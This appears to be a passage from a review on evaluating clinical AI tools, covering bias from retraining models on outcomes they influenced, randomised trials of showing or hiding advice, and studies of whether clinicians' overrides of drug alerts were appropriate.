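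*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to flu vaccination. If a vaccination campaign succeeds, the records show little flu, and a naive analyst may conclude that people no longer need the vaccine. The paper proves that a model retrained on outcomes its own predictions have changed can alternate between two predictions indefinitely. For example, suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of emergency admission without extra care and a 10% risk with it, and doctors provide the care when the model's estimate is above 20%. The original model estimates 40%, so doctors provide the care and only 10% of the patients need admission. A model trained on those results estimates 10%, so doctors stop the extra care, admissions return to 40%, and the next model estimates 40% again.

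In other cases, the estimate settles at a value between these extremes, which describes the patients' risk only while doctors keep using the model. A doctor can't learn from either result what will happen if she does nothing. Liley and colleagues also show that a better training method can worsen the model's performance in use, so a hospital might reject an improved model because its results look poor.

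### Wrong predictions that come true

A wrong prediction can also appear correct because doctors acted on it. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. Doctors who trust the model switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now contain an apparently correct prediction, and retraining on them strengthens the error.

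Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 patients, about 10% of whom died. When the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor believed it, the program changed the patient's outcome from survival to death and added the altered record to the data for the next update. When the doctor always believed the model, the false positive rate (the share of survivors the model wrongly predicted would die) kept rising with each update.

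AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. In one experiment, AUC stayed almost constant while false positives rose, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order but classified more of them as likely to die.

The rise was slower when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared two models in a later simulation. One had a 20% false positive rate, but the simulated staff corrected half of its errors at random. The other had a 10% rate and no correction. About the same number of errors entered the records at the first update, but the model with human correction deteriorated less over time. Overrides can therefore keep future training data cleaner,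 but automation bias removes this protection because staff who accept wrong predictions let those errors into the data.

A hospital can't detect this problem in a silent trial, in which the model runs without showing staff its predictions. Nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't affect any patient's outcome.

### Estimates of the harm from retraining

How much retraining damages a model depends heavily on how often its alerts change outcomes. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated models using data from 130,000 patients at two hospital systems. One model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers assumed that staff acted on its warnings and prevented death in 5% of the cases it had correctly predicted. After one retraining, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share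 of survivors it correctly marked as low risk, fell from 44% to 27%.

Those falls came partly from deaths that the alerts prevented, but the simulation also assumed that up to 1% of patients whom the model correctly marked as safe would die from neglect by staff. In intensive care, survivors greatly outnumber deaths, so even 1% can add many altered records. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. It concludes that no single updating method seems to work in every setting.

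Evidence from a working hospital is more reassuring. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which predicts patient deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

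Colacci and colleagues then used these findings to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch's actual use, alerts prevented about 10% of the outcomes the model had correctly predicted. They estimate that each retraining would change AUC by less than 2%, although the changes would add up. This is much smaller than the loss Vaid and colleagues found with a 5% prevention rate, so not every model should be expected to collapse after an update. But the Toronto estimate comes from a conference poster about one system, and it depends on clinicians' and reviewers' judgments about what would have happened without an alert.

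### Checking outcomes and keeping some cases clean

Singh and colleagues describe one of several possible safeguards for training on overrides. They would test the trained model against outcome records held out of training. If the actions it rated higher tended to have worse outcomes, they would reject the model and retrain it with stronger initial assumptions about clinicians' capability. This test might catch the reversed capability scores in the heart-failure example.

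The check depends on reliable outcome data. Patients change insurers or go to other hospitals, and their records may omit gradual losses of function. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical AI, notes that outcomes may take hours, days or months to arrive. Comparisons between patients can also be misleading. If doctors mostly refer their sickest patients, referred patients may spend more time in hospital than others even when referral helps them. Singh and colleagues say that developers need the statistical methods researchers use to estimate treatment effects from ordinary medical records, but don't develop those methods for override data.

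*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that stay accurate after a hospital adopts them, even though their use makes patients' outcomes worse. It also finds that if a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, that may be a sign that it is helping. Developers therefore need to check whether care improved as well as whether the predictions came true.

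Holding some records back from training doesn't solve this if the model had already influenced those patients' care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires current data from patients whose doctors didn't use the model. A hospital could get such data by withholding the score for a small group, but Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once the tool is part of standard care. The control group of a randomised trial can provide similar data. However, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, prove that simply averaging a model's results in the treated and untreated groups can make the worse of two models look better. They instead reweight the treated patients so that their mix of outcomes resembles what would have occurred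 without treatment.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't involve withholding the tool. In the simplest case, it adds the events that the tool prevented back into the calculation:

**corrected predictive value = observed predictive value + (events prevented ÷ patients flagged)**

In the earlier example, this gives 20% + (40 ÷ 100) = 60%, which is correct. The 40 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe an event that didn't happen. The method combines the change in treatment rates with an estimate of how well the treatment works. It recovered the true values in simulations, but it assumes that the estimate accounts for every important difference between treated and untreated patients. Nobody can confirm this from the data. The method also applies only to tools that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and affect care through alerts.

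Developers could instead remove suspect cases before retraining. In their 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every patient the model had flagged. Vaid and colleagues found that removing patients whose care had changed because of the model helped only partly. Colacci and colleagues also think removal may help. However, removing these cases excludes many of the sickest patients, who are often the most useful for learning to predict deterioration.

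Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing some suppressed recommendations again and comparing the software's advice with guidelines. A system could display a suppressed recommendation for a random 50 of every 1,000 eligible patients. But if clinicians override it because they lack skill, showing it again will mostly produce more overrides for the same reason. This works better if experienced clinicians see some of the cases, or if reviewers judge them without relying on the overrides.

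### Comparison with audit-only logging

Audit-only logging avoids suppression bias and circular capability scores, but the software still affects patients' records. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, using a model to predict kidney injury prevented some later deaths. A separate model, trained on the resulting records to predict death, lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A hospital that never retrains its own tool may still pass data affected by that tool to the developers of the next one.

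A hospital that leaves a model unchanged also gives up the improvements that retraining could bring. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 did much worse over the following two decades than one updated every year with correct outcomes. When wrong predictions contaminated the outcomes, the unchanged model did better than the updated one. So the case for retraining depends on whether a hospital can identify the patients whose outcomes the software affected.

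A log can help with this by showing which patients had an alert and whether the staff acted on it. Vaid's group concludes in its published study that hospitals may have to record the use of models to keep future ones viable. Hospitals would then need to keep the logs for as long as developers use the patients' data, which could be much longer than the six months in the EU's AI Act.

Developers could also have clinical reviewers sort a sample of overrides into the five types and train only on those where the reviewers agree that the recommendation was wrong. This would take clinicians' time and yield hundreds or thousands of examples instead of hundreds of thousands. Singh and colleagues could test whether the larger set is more useful by training one model on all the overrides, weighted by capability, and another on the reviewed set. They could then compare both models on patients whose care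 neither had influenced.

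## The case for measuring decision quality with trials and independent judgements

A routine log has no records of patients whose care the software never influenced. Supporters of independent measurement see this gap as a problem for any hospital that wants to know whether software improves its clinicians' decisions. The hospital has to create the missing data by hiding some recommendations, asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the recommendation, or testing them on cases with known answers.

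Testing the software on its own isn't enough, because accurate advice can still make decisions worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model in which the benefit of advice has two parts:

**benefit of advice = value of the information it adds − harm from using it badly**

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease. A positive blood test multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the chance to 50%. The software then reports a high risk, based only on the same test. If the doctor treats this as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by nine again, she will believe the chance is 90%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. It makes her estimate less accurate than it was before the advice, even though the software interpreted the test correctly. Both parts of the benefit depend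 on what the doctor already knew, so a hospital can't estimate the benefit without some evidence of unaided judgement.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a complete record of unaided judgements wouldn't show which were right, because of the selective labels problem. If a doctor gives antibiotics to a patient with a fever and she recovers, nobody can find out whether the drug cured her or she had a virus and would have recovered anyway.

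Untreated infections are much easier to spot in patient records than unnecessary treatment. An infected patient left untreated usually gets worse, so the error appears in the records, but a patient who didn't need treatment gets better anyway, which makes the decision to treat look like a success. If doctors followed a tool that recommended antibiotics for every fever, all the visible errors would disappear.

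### Randomly hiding the recommendation

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) partly solve the problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The software produces a recommendation for every case, and researchers randomize whether the human sees it. They then compare decisions and outcomes in the two groups, which lets them estimate the difference between the groups' error rates, but not the error rate in either group.

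In an invented example, a trial has 1,000 patients in each group. A wrong decision means leaving untreated a patient who then deteriorates, or treating one who would have stayed well without treatment.

| | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated and deteriorated | 40 | 60 |
| Untreated and stayed well | 660 | 600 |
| Treated | 300 | 340 |

The first row gives the missed cases directly. Doctors who saw the advice missed 20 fewer.

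The needless treatments are somewhere among the treated patients, and nobody can pick them out. But let *W* be the number of patients in each group who would stay well without treatment. Nobody knows *W* either. Because chance formed the groups, though, it should be about the same in both. Everyone counted in *W* was either left untreated and stayed well, or received treatment needlessly. So the number of needless treatments is *W* − 660 with the advice and *W* − 600 without it. Subtracting one from the other gives:

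**(*W* − 660) − (*W* − 600) = −60**

The unknown *W* cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. Showing the advice prevented 60 needless treatments and 20 missed cases per 1,000 patients, or 80 wrong decisions in total. If *W* is 800, the error rates are 18% with the advice and 26% without it. If *W* is 750, they are 13% and 21%. We can't determine *W* from the trial, but the difference is eight percentage points in both cases.

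Chance still makes the two groups slightly different, so the estimate has a margin of error. In this example the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points.

The two kinds of error may not be equally bad, so Ben-Michael and colleagues let the user weight them. Suppose the advice had prevented 20 missed cases but caused 40 needless treatments. Showing it would be worthwhile only if a needless treatment is less than half as bad as a missed case. Clinicians and patients have to make that judgement, because the trial measures only how many errors of each kind the advice prevents or causes.

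### Assumptions behind the method

The calculation depends on four assumptions. The first is that chance decides who sees the advice, which is easy to arrange in software. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being assigned to either group. If a hospital always shows the alert for its sickest patients, the trial can't measure the alert's effect on them.

The advice must affect the patient only through the decision the researchers are counting, and in a hospital this condition could easily fail. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert may check the patient every hour even though the doctor still withholds antibiotics, and those checks may prevent harm. The researchers would then wrongly attribute the benefit of the nurse's checks to the doctor's decision.

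Finally, seeing advice on one case must not change decisions on other cases. This assumption is probably the hardest to defend when a clinician uses the same tool every day.

The method doesn't require a record of everything the clinician considered, a large advantage over most analyses of hospital data. If a doctor treats a patient because he looks grey and sweaty but doesn't write that down, the comparison still works because chance alone decided whether she saw the advice.

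### The Wisconsin bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature or to require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and nine facts about criminal history, contributes to a recommendation for one or the other. The researchers randomised whether the judge received it, and analysed 1,891 first arrests.

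In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (about 30%) when the recommendation was hidden and in 232 of 948 (24.5%) when the judge could see it. Agreement therefore rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

The hidden group shows that the judge would have agreed with about 70% of recommendations without a score. An ordinary log would have held only the second group, in which the judge accepted 75.5%, and a reader might have concluded that the score had a strong influence.

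The extra agreement didn't bring a detectable gain in accuracy, as none of the differences in error rates was statistically significant. An error here meant requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again, or releasing someone who was. The judge also showed no clear improvement in choosing which recommendations to override. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results, from about 40% of the enrolled cases, as an illustration of the method. The results don't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

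### From courts to hospitals

The design would work in a hospital, but the result provides almost no evidence about clinical software. A bail score with a few inputs is very different from a model that processes scans or notes, and judges differ from doctors in training, available information and time.

The definition of a right decision also fits bail better than medicine, because it depends only on what would have happened without the intervention. Cash bail counts as right for anyone who would have been arrested again if released without it. By the same rule, surgery would count as right for any patient who would have died without it, including one who would have died even with it, after a painful recovery. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that considering both outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions. The method therefore suits choices such as whether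 to give a well-tested treatment, where the main uncertainty is who needs it.

Their version also covers only two options, but many clinical decisions involve choosing among several drugs and doses. A bail hearing has one decision-maker, while a hospital patient may see a dozen staff, only some of whom have the tool switched on.

### Clinicians who adapt to the tool

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) criticise the bail trial for assuming that cases don't affect one another. They report that only one judge took part and saw the score only on even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score half the time may give it less weight than one who always sees it.

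Suppose a tool's advice differs from a doctor's own decision in 30% of cases, always by recommending treatment. If she sees the advice for half her patients, she follows it in 40% of the cases where they differ, and the trial finds that showing advice raises treatment by 12 percentage points. If she saw it for every patient, she might follow it in 60% of such cases, and the effect would be 18 points. The trial would have underestimated the tool's influence by a third. Alert fatigue would tend to make the trial overestimate that influence, because a doctor who gets half the alerts is less tired of them. Raji and Liu tested such effects by simulating judges with the bail data, so their results show only how large the distortion could be. They propose randomising decision-makers as well as cases to address it.

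In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They define a tool's total effect as the sum of an immediate effect, from seeing the tool for the first time, and a habituation effect, from having used it for a while. A tool might raise accuracy by five points on first use and lower it by seven through habituation, leaving clinicians two points less accurate than without it. A short trial would measure the initial gain but miss the later loss, so its results would favour buying the tool.

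In the proposed design, some clinicians have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing the decisions of clinicians who have lost the tool with those of colleagues who never had it directly tests for loss of skill. The software still records the recommendations it would have made to clinicians who can't see them. With five time periods, the design has ten schedules, so it needs at least ten clinicians, and many more for a precise answer.

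### Designs that don't hide the advice

Hospitals can also measure decision quality in other ways, each of which fills a different gap in the log.

| Design | What it can identify | What stays unknown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly hiding advice | Effect of the advice on decisions and errors | Error rate in each group | Many patients, some without the advice |
| Judgement before advice | Which decisions the advice changed | Whether the changes were right | Extra time on each case |
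| Cases with known answers | How often clinicians accept wrong advice in those cases | Whether they do the same with ordinary patients | Preparing cases, clinicians' time |
| Blinded expert review | Whether experts would have made the same decision | What the other choice would have led to | Experts' time |
| Silent deployment | The tool's accuracy on local patients | How clinicians respond to it | Delay before the tool can help |
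| Staggered roll-out | Effect of the tool on care and outcomes | Which individual decisions were wrong | Months of planning and waiting |

Recording a clinician's judgement before showing the AI's advice is the most direct way to see who changed their mind. This takes time, but a hospital can do it for a sample of cases. If clinicians receive 1,000 recommendations a week and recording a first judgement takes 30 seconds, doing so for every case would take more than eight hours, while doing so for a random tenth would take 50 minutes. The method works best when the clinician opens the case before the software has produced any advice, as with a scan. It is harder to use with a sepsis alert, because the alert is often what makes the doctor think about sepsis. The hospital still needs a reference standard to learn whether each change was an improvement.

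Cases with known answers supply that standard. A radiology department could add old X-rays with biopsy-proven results to the reading queue, some with deliberately wrong software marks. Recent studies have used separate test sessions instead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on patients whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. Some clinicians worked without AI, some saw every AI prediction, and some saw all but a subset of potentially harmful predictions that the researchers withheld. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* had each pharmacist check 100 mock prescriptions with AI and 100 without, in random order, so each served as their own comparison.

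Some decisions have no single right answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, critical care physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for each of four to six difficult cases, and a panel of sepsis experts rated the choices. Experts can give partial credit to a reasonable second-best plan, which right-or-wrong scoring doesn't allow.

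Like small samples of overrides, tests with known answers are rarely precise enough to grade individual clinicians. They also tend to contain far more wrong advice than real software produces, because at realistic error rates they would need thousands of cases. Clinicians who notice the errors may become more suspicious of the advice than usual.

In a blinded review, experts read a real patient's chart and judge the decision without knowing whether software recommended it. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* used a version of this. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 encounters, with a list of diagnoses and orders from either one of two models or the patient's own clinician. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing. Each received $1,000, or $12.50 per chart. A hospital could review a sample of accepted recommendations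 in the same way, mixed with decisions that clinicians had made without advice.

### Evidence from each form of deployment

Which of these measurements a hospital can make depends on how it deploys its software. Poursoltan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego distinguish four ways of deploying it.

In silent deployment, where staff don't see the software's output, the hospital can check its accuracy, compare groups of patients and count the alerts that staff would have received. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran this way for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 and stored its predictions of how long each child would stay. If staff had seen the predictions, they might have planned discharges around them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities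 for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS trust silently ran software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, then used the results to choose settings and prepare its safety documents.

Silent deployment also records clinicians' unaided decisions, so a hospital can find the cases where clinicians and the software would have disagreed. Selective labels are still a problem because the clinicians' own treatment hides some outcomes. Silent trials also can't measure automation bias, since no one responds to the software. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research that found wide variation in how these trials are reported and no formal guidance for running them.

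Only the second form, with a "human in the loop", produces acceptances and overrides. Poursoltan and colleagues prefer to test whether the tool helps through randomisation, where feasible. If it isn't, a hospital can introduce the tool ward by ward and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting, or compare outcomes after launch with a forecast based on earlier trends. It can also compare patients just below and just above the alert threshold. If an alert appears at a risk of 30%, patients at 29% and 31% should be nearly identical except that staff receive alerts only for the second group. This method, called regression discontinuity, doesn't require withholding the tool from anyone, but it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold.

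In the third form, with a "human on the loop", the software acts first and staff review some of its actions afterwards. In the fourth, it works automatically and passes staff only the cases that meet set criteria. An override rate means little in either form, because staff don't see most cases before the software acts. The useful measurements are whether the software hands over the right cases, whether staff catch errors in time to correct them, and what happens to patients. Hospitals that judge quality by override logs will therefore lose even that evidence as they automate more.

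### A randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent trials of this kind, run in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half used a tool, built on the language model GPT-4o, that read their notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Because the trial randomised clinicians instead of patients, no clinician had to switch between working with the tool and working without it.

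Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The trial makes a large effect in either direction unlikely but leaves a modest benefit possible.

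Expert reviewers saw a clearer difference. They were more likely to rate the treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had used AI (odds ratio 1.71). However, the officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the officers' decisions.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The clinical officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered only 284 of these responses justified. Yet few patients in either group had a treatment failure. Expert ratings and patient outcomes evidently measure different things, so a hospital that collects only one could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

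### Cost and delay

The main objection to these methods is cost. *AI as an intervention*, which favours judging AI by patients' outcomes, accepts that randomised trials are expensive and recommends starting with silent trials and analysis of existing data. The Kenyan trial needed about 9,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

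Trials that count wrong decisions can be much smaller than trials that count serious harm, because wrong decisions are more common. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per group, before any allowance for grouping by clinician. Detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 15% takes about 900. However, somebody has to judge the decisions, and the result depends on those judgements. The software may add little cost, since the language model used in Kenya cost four cents per patient.

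Delay is a more serious objection, since AI models change quickly. For the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues recruited patients from April to July 2025 and published the results in June 2026, after developers had released several newer models. They describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment. Some of the evidence, such as how often clinicians ignore a red signal, stays useful after the model is replaced. A hospital can also rerun a set of cases with known answers within days of an update, and keep hiding the AI's advice in a small random share of cases so that the comparison stays current.

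### Ethics and artificial behaviour

Until a tool has been shown to help, patients without its advice still receive ordinary care, as they would have if the hospital had never bought it. A hospital that can't launch the tool everywhere at once can also choose at random which wards get it first. Withholding advice that might save someone is much harder to justify once there is good evidence of benefit, and the threshold comparison or known-answer cases are then easier to defend.

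Silent deployment raises a similar problem, because the software may flag a dangerous condition without anyone seeing the alert. But it avoids exposing patients to untested advice. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that US ethics boards can typically review such studies quickly, although they must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device. Fictitious cases planted in a busy queue take time from real patients. Departments would have to keep the number small and remove the cases before anyone acted on them.

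Critics also doubt that clinicians in a study behave as they do at work. A mistake on a mock prescription harms nobody, and a doctor who knows she is being tested may check more carefully. But simulations can randomise cleanly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* assigned AI help case by case, and the AI also generated suggestions in the background for the other cases. Three judges scored the diagnoses without knowing which physicians had seen the AI's suggestions, though the physicians knew when they had help.

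A planned influenza trial in China goes further to keep behaviour natural. According to *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, clinicians in the control group won't know the AI exists, and the others will see its predictions under the label "Decision Support Tool". The consent form will tell patients that the study aims to improve influenza diagnosis, without mentioning AI. This should reduce artificial behaviour, but it withholds a fact that many patients would want to know. The Kenyan researchers told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, and asked both patients and clinical officers for written consent.

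## When clinicians overrule the system, who is right?

If clinicians override 90% of a hospital's alerts, the alerts may be mostly wrong, or the clinicians may be ignoring good advice. A manager will switch off some alerts or send staff for training, depending on which they blame. To choose sensibly, the hospital has to find out who was right in a sample of cases.

Most of the evidence comes from older decision support systems that issue drug alerts by fixed rules, such as a warning whenever a patient's record lists two drugs that interact. These alerts often fail because the rules take little account of the individual patient, so the results are a poor guide to how often clinicians should override a model that reads scans or notes.

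### Overrides of drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. That share varied widely even within a single type of alert, from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergies, 43.9% to 88.8% for doses, and 0% to 95% for drug interactions.

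*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, one of the 23 studies, examined interaction alerts in primary care. Providers at 36 practices linked to two Boston hospitals received 24,849 of these alerts over three years and overrode about 60%. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 often exposed patients to serious risks, including a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antidepressants and some other drugs (34 cases).

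Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found far fewer appropriate overrides in the same group of practices. Providers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function, and reviewers judged only 85 of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. The share of appropriate overrides was lowest for new prescriptions, at about 5%, compared with about 36% for renewals.

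At the other extreme, only 7.3% of the alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed from the Seoul emergency department were clinically relevant, so physicians were usually right to override them.

| Study | Type of alert | Where the sample came from | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Mostly dose and kidney function | The 20 most overridden drug alerts | 340 of 355 (96%) |
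| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions | The 62 most frequent overriders | 338 of 496 (68%) |
| Cho and colleagues | Kidney function | Two-thirds from the 25 most frequent overriders | 85 of 289 (29%) |

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are justified. If the reviewers were right, overriding reduced errors in Seoul and, on the whole, for the interaction alerts in Boston. But the providers would have made fewer errors by accepting every kidney alert.

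A provider's override rate was also a poor guide to the quality of their overrides. The most frequent overriders in Cho and colleagues' study rejected 95.0% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 28.4% of those overrides appropriate. The corresponding figures for the comparison group were 78.9% and 31.6%. The frequent overriders made more inappropriate overrides, about 68 per 100 alerts against 54, mainly because they rejected more alerts.

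### Why the results vary so much

How often clinicians are right to override probably depends most on the quality of the alerts. Suppose a doctor overrides 90% of wrong alerts and 30% of right ones. At a hospital where 900 of 1,000 alerts are wrong, she overrides 810 wrong alerts and 30 right ones, so 96% of her overrides are appropriate. If she moves to a hospital where only 300 of 1,000 are wrong, she overrides 270 wrong alerts and 210 right ones, and the share falls to 56%, even though she is just as good at telling right alerts from wrong ones.

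A hospital that removes its worst alerts should therefore expect the share of appropriate overrides to fall, even if its doctors are as careful as before. This may partly explain the Boston results. A committee there had already cut many false alarms from the interaction alerts, and the kidney alerts no longer covered patients with only mild loss of function. The Seoul sample, by contrast, came from alerts that physicians often overrode, which probably included many irrelevant ones.

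Some alerts are wrong because a fixed limit doesn't suit the patients. Intensive care staff overrode maximum-dose alerts for insulin more than for any other drug, according to *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, a summary on PSNet, a US government patient safety site. Reviewers judged almost 90% of the maximum-dose overrides appropriate. Very ill patients can need unusually large doses of insulin, so a limit designed for ordinary patients is likely to produce many false alarms.

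Clinicians may usually be right to override a type of alert at some hospitals but not at others. Most studies in Poly and colleagues' review found that clinicians were usually right to override allergy alerts. But *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that, at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, reviewers found allergy alerts among those staff most often overrode inappropriately. Staff received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered for inpatients, and clinicians across both hospitals overrode 95% of all alerts. With so many alerts, staff could easily have dismissed a serious allergy warning along with the rest.

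The samples also differ. None of the studies in the table drew a simple random sample of a hospital's overrides. Park and colleagues excluded interaction alerts and other alerts whose relevance was hard to judge, which probably left them with clearer cases than clinicians usually face.

Finally, reviewers use different criteria to judge overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers first decided whether each override was acceptable given the drugs involved, then checked the patient's record to see whether the provider had followed through on any stated plan. Providers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the records showed that they did so in only 43. Across all 338 appropriate overrides, providers had followed through in 214. If an override counted as appropriate only when the provider followed through, the share of overrides judged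 appropriate would fall from 68% to 43%.

The choice of criteria may also explain an odd result in Poly and colleagues' review. In the primary care study, researchers judged 68% of interaction overrides appropriate. Several of them also studied outpatients over the same three years and judged only 12% appropriate.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show which criteria are best. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, Cohen's kappa for appropriateness ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, compared with 0.28 for physicians' responses in Seoul. But Cho and colleagues revised their criteria until reviewers agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases. High agreement reached this way shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, though the criteria could still be bad.

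### Harm after inappropriate overrides

A better test of reviewers' judgements is whether patients come to more harm after overrides that reviewers call inappropriate. Only five of the 23 studies made this comparison, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. In the most detailed study, of intensive care patients in 2016 and 2017, researchers recorded 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Patients whose doctors had inappropriately overridden an alert also stayed in intensive care about two days longer.

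The difference in event rates between inappropriate and appropriate overrides depended on the type of alert. For kidney alerts, there were 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones. For dose alerts, the rates were much closer, at 17.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 11.1 per 100 appropriate ones, so patients were still at considerable risk when a doctor had good reason to exceed the dose limit.

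CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, reports that about four in five overrides in this study were appropriate. At that rate, in 100 typical overrides, the 20 inappropriate ones would lead to about 3.3 adverse events and the 80 appropriate ones to about 2.2. Roughly two in five events would follow an override that reviewers considered justified, so an investigator who starts from an injury can't assume the override was a mistake.

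Poly and colleagues describe a case in which a plausible reason for an override turned out to be wrong. An alert warned of a patient's earlier reaction to vancomycin, an antibiotic. The prescriber overrode it on the grounds that the patient had taken the drug before without an allergic reaction, and the patient developed a rash.

These studies don't prove that inappropriate overrides caused all the extra harm. Very sick patients may need riskier drugs and also have more complications whatever the prescriber does. Reviewers who know that a patient came to harm may judge the override more harshly. Adverse drug events can also be too rare for a firm comparison. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, which identified only seven such events. The events were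 more likely after inappropriate overrides, but a few different cases could have changed that result.

Still, the sixfold difference in the 2016–17 study suggests that reviewers can usually identify the more dangerous overrides. Hospitals should therefore worry about inappropriate overrides even where most overrides are justified.

### What clinicians know that the software doesn't

Chart reviews could make clinicians look worse than they are, because reviewers judge an override mainly from the patient's record, which is also where the software gets its information. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers sometimes said that a patient had already taken two interacting drugs together, but the reviewers found no evidence of it. The provider may have been mistaken, or the patient may have mentioned a prescription from another clinic and nobody wrote it down.

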